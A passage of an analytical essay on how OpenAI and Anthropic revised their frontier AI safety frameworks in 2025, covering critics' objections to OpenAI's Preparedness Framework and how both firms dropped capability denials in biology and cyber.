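Critics of OpenAI's framework, writing in April and May 2025 before the cyber cases, shared a concern that a developer may find out too late that its reassurance was wrong. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had stopped treating unknown dangers as a separate category and would now revise the framework only once a danger became known. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber, and thought the framework was not much of a commitment because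 it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up their claims of inability in biology without a confirmed attack, and OpenAI raised its cyber rating because of test results. The record therefore does not support the strongest form of this warning, that developers withdraw their claims only after harm. In cyber, however, the misuse came first, and Anthropic kept its denial of catastrophic capabilities for about three months after reporting the espionage campaign.

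One reason for the difference is that Anthropic's policy set a threshold for biological weapons but none for cyber. With Opus 4, uncertainty was therefore enough to bring in stronger protections for biology but not for cyber.
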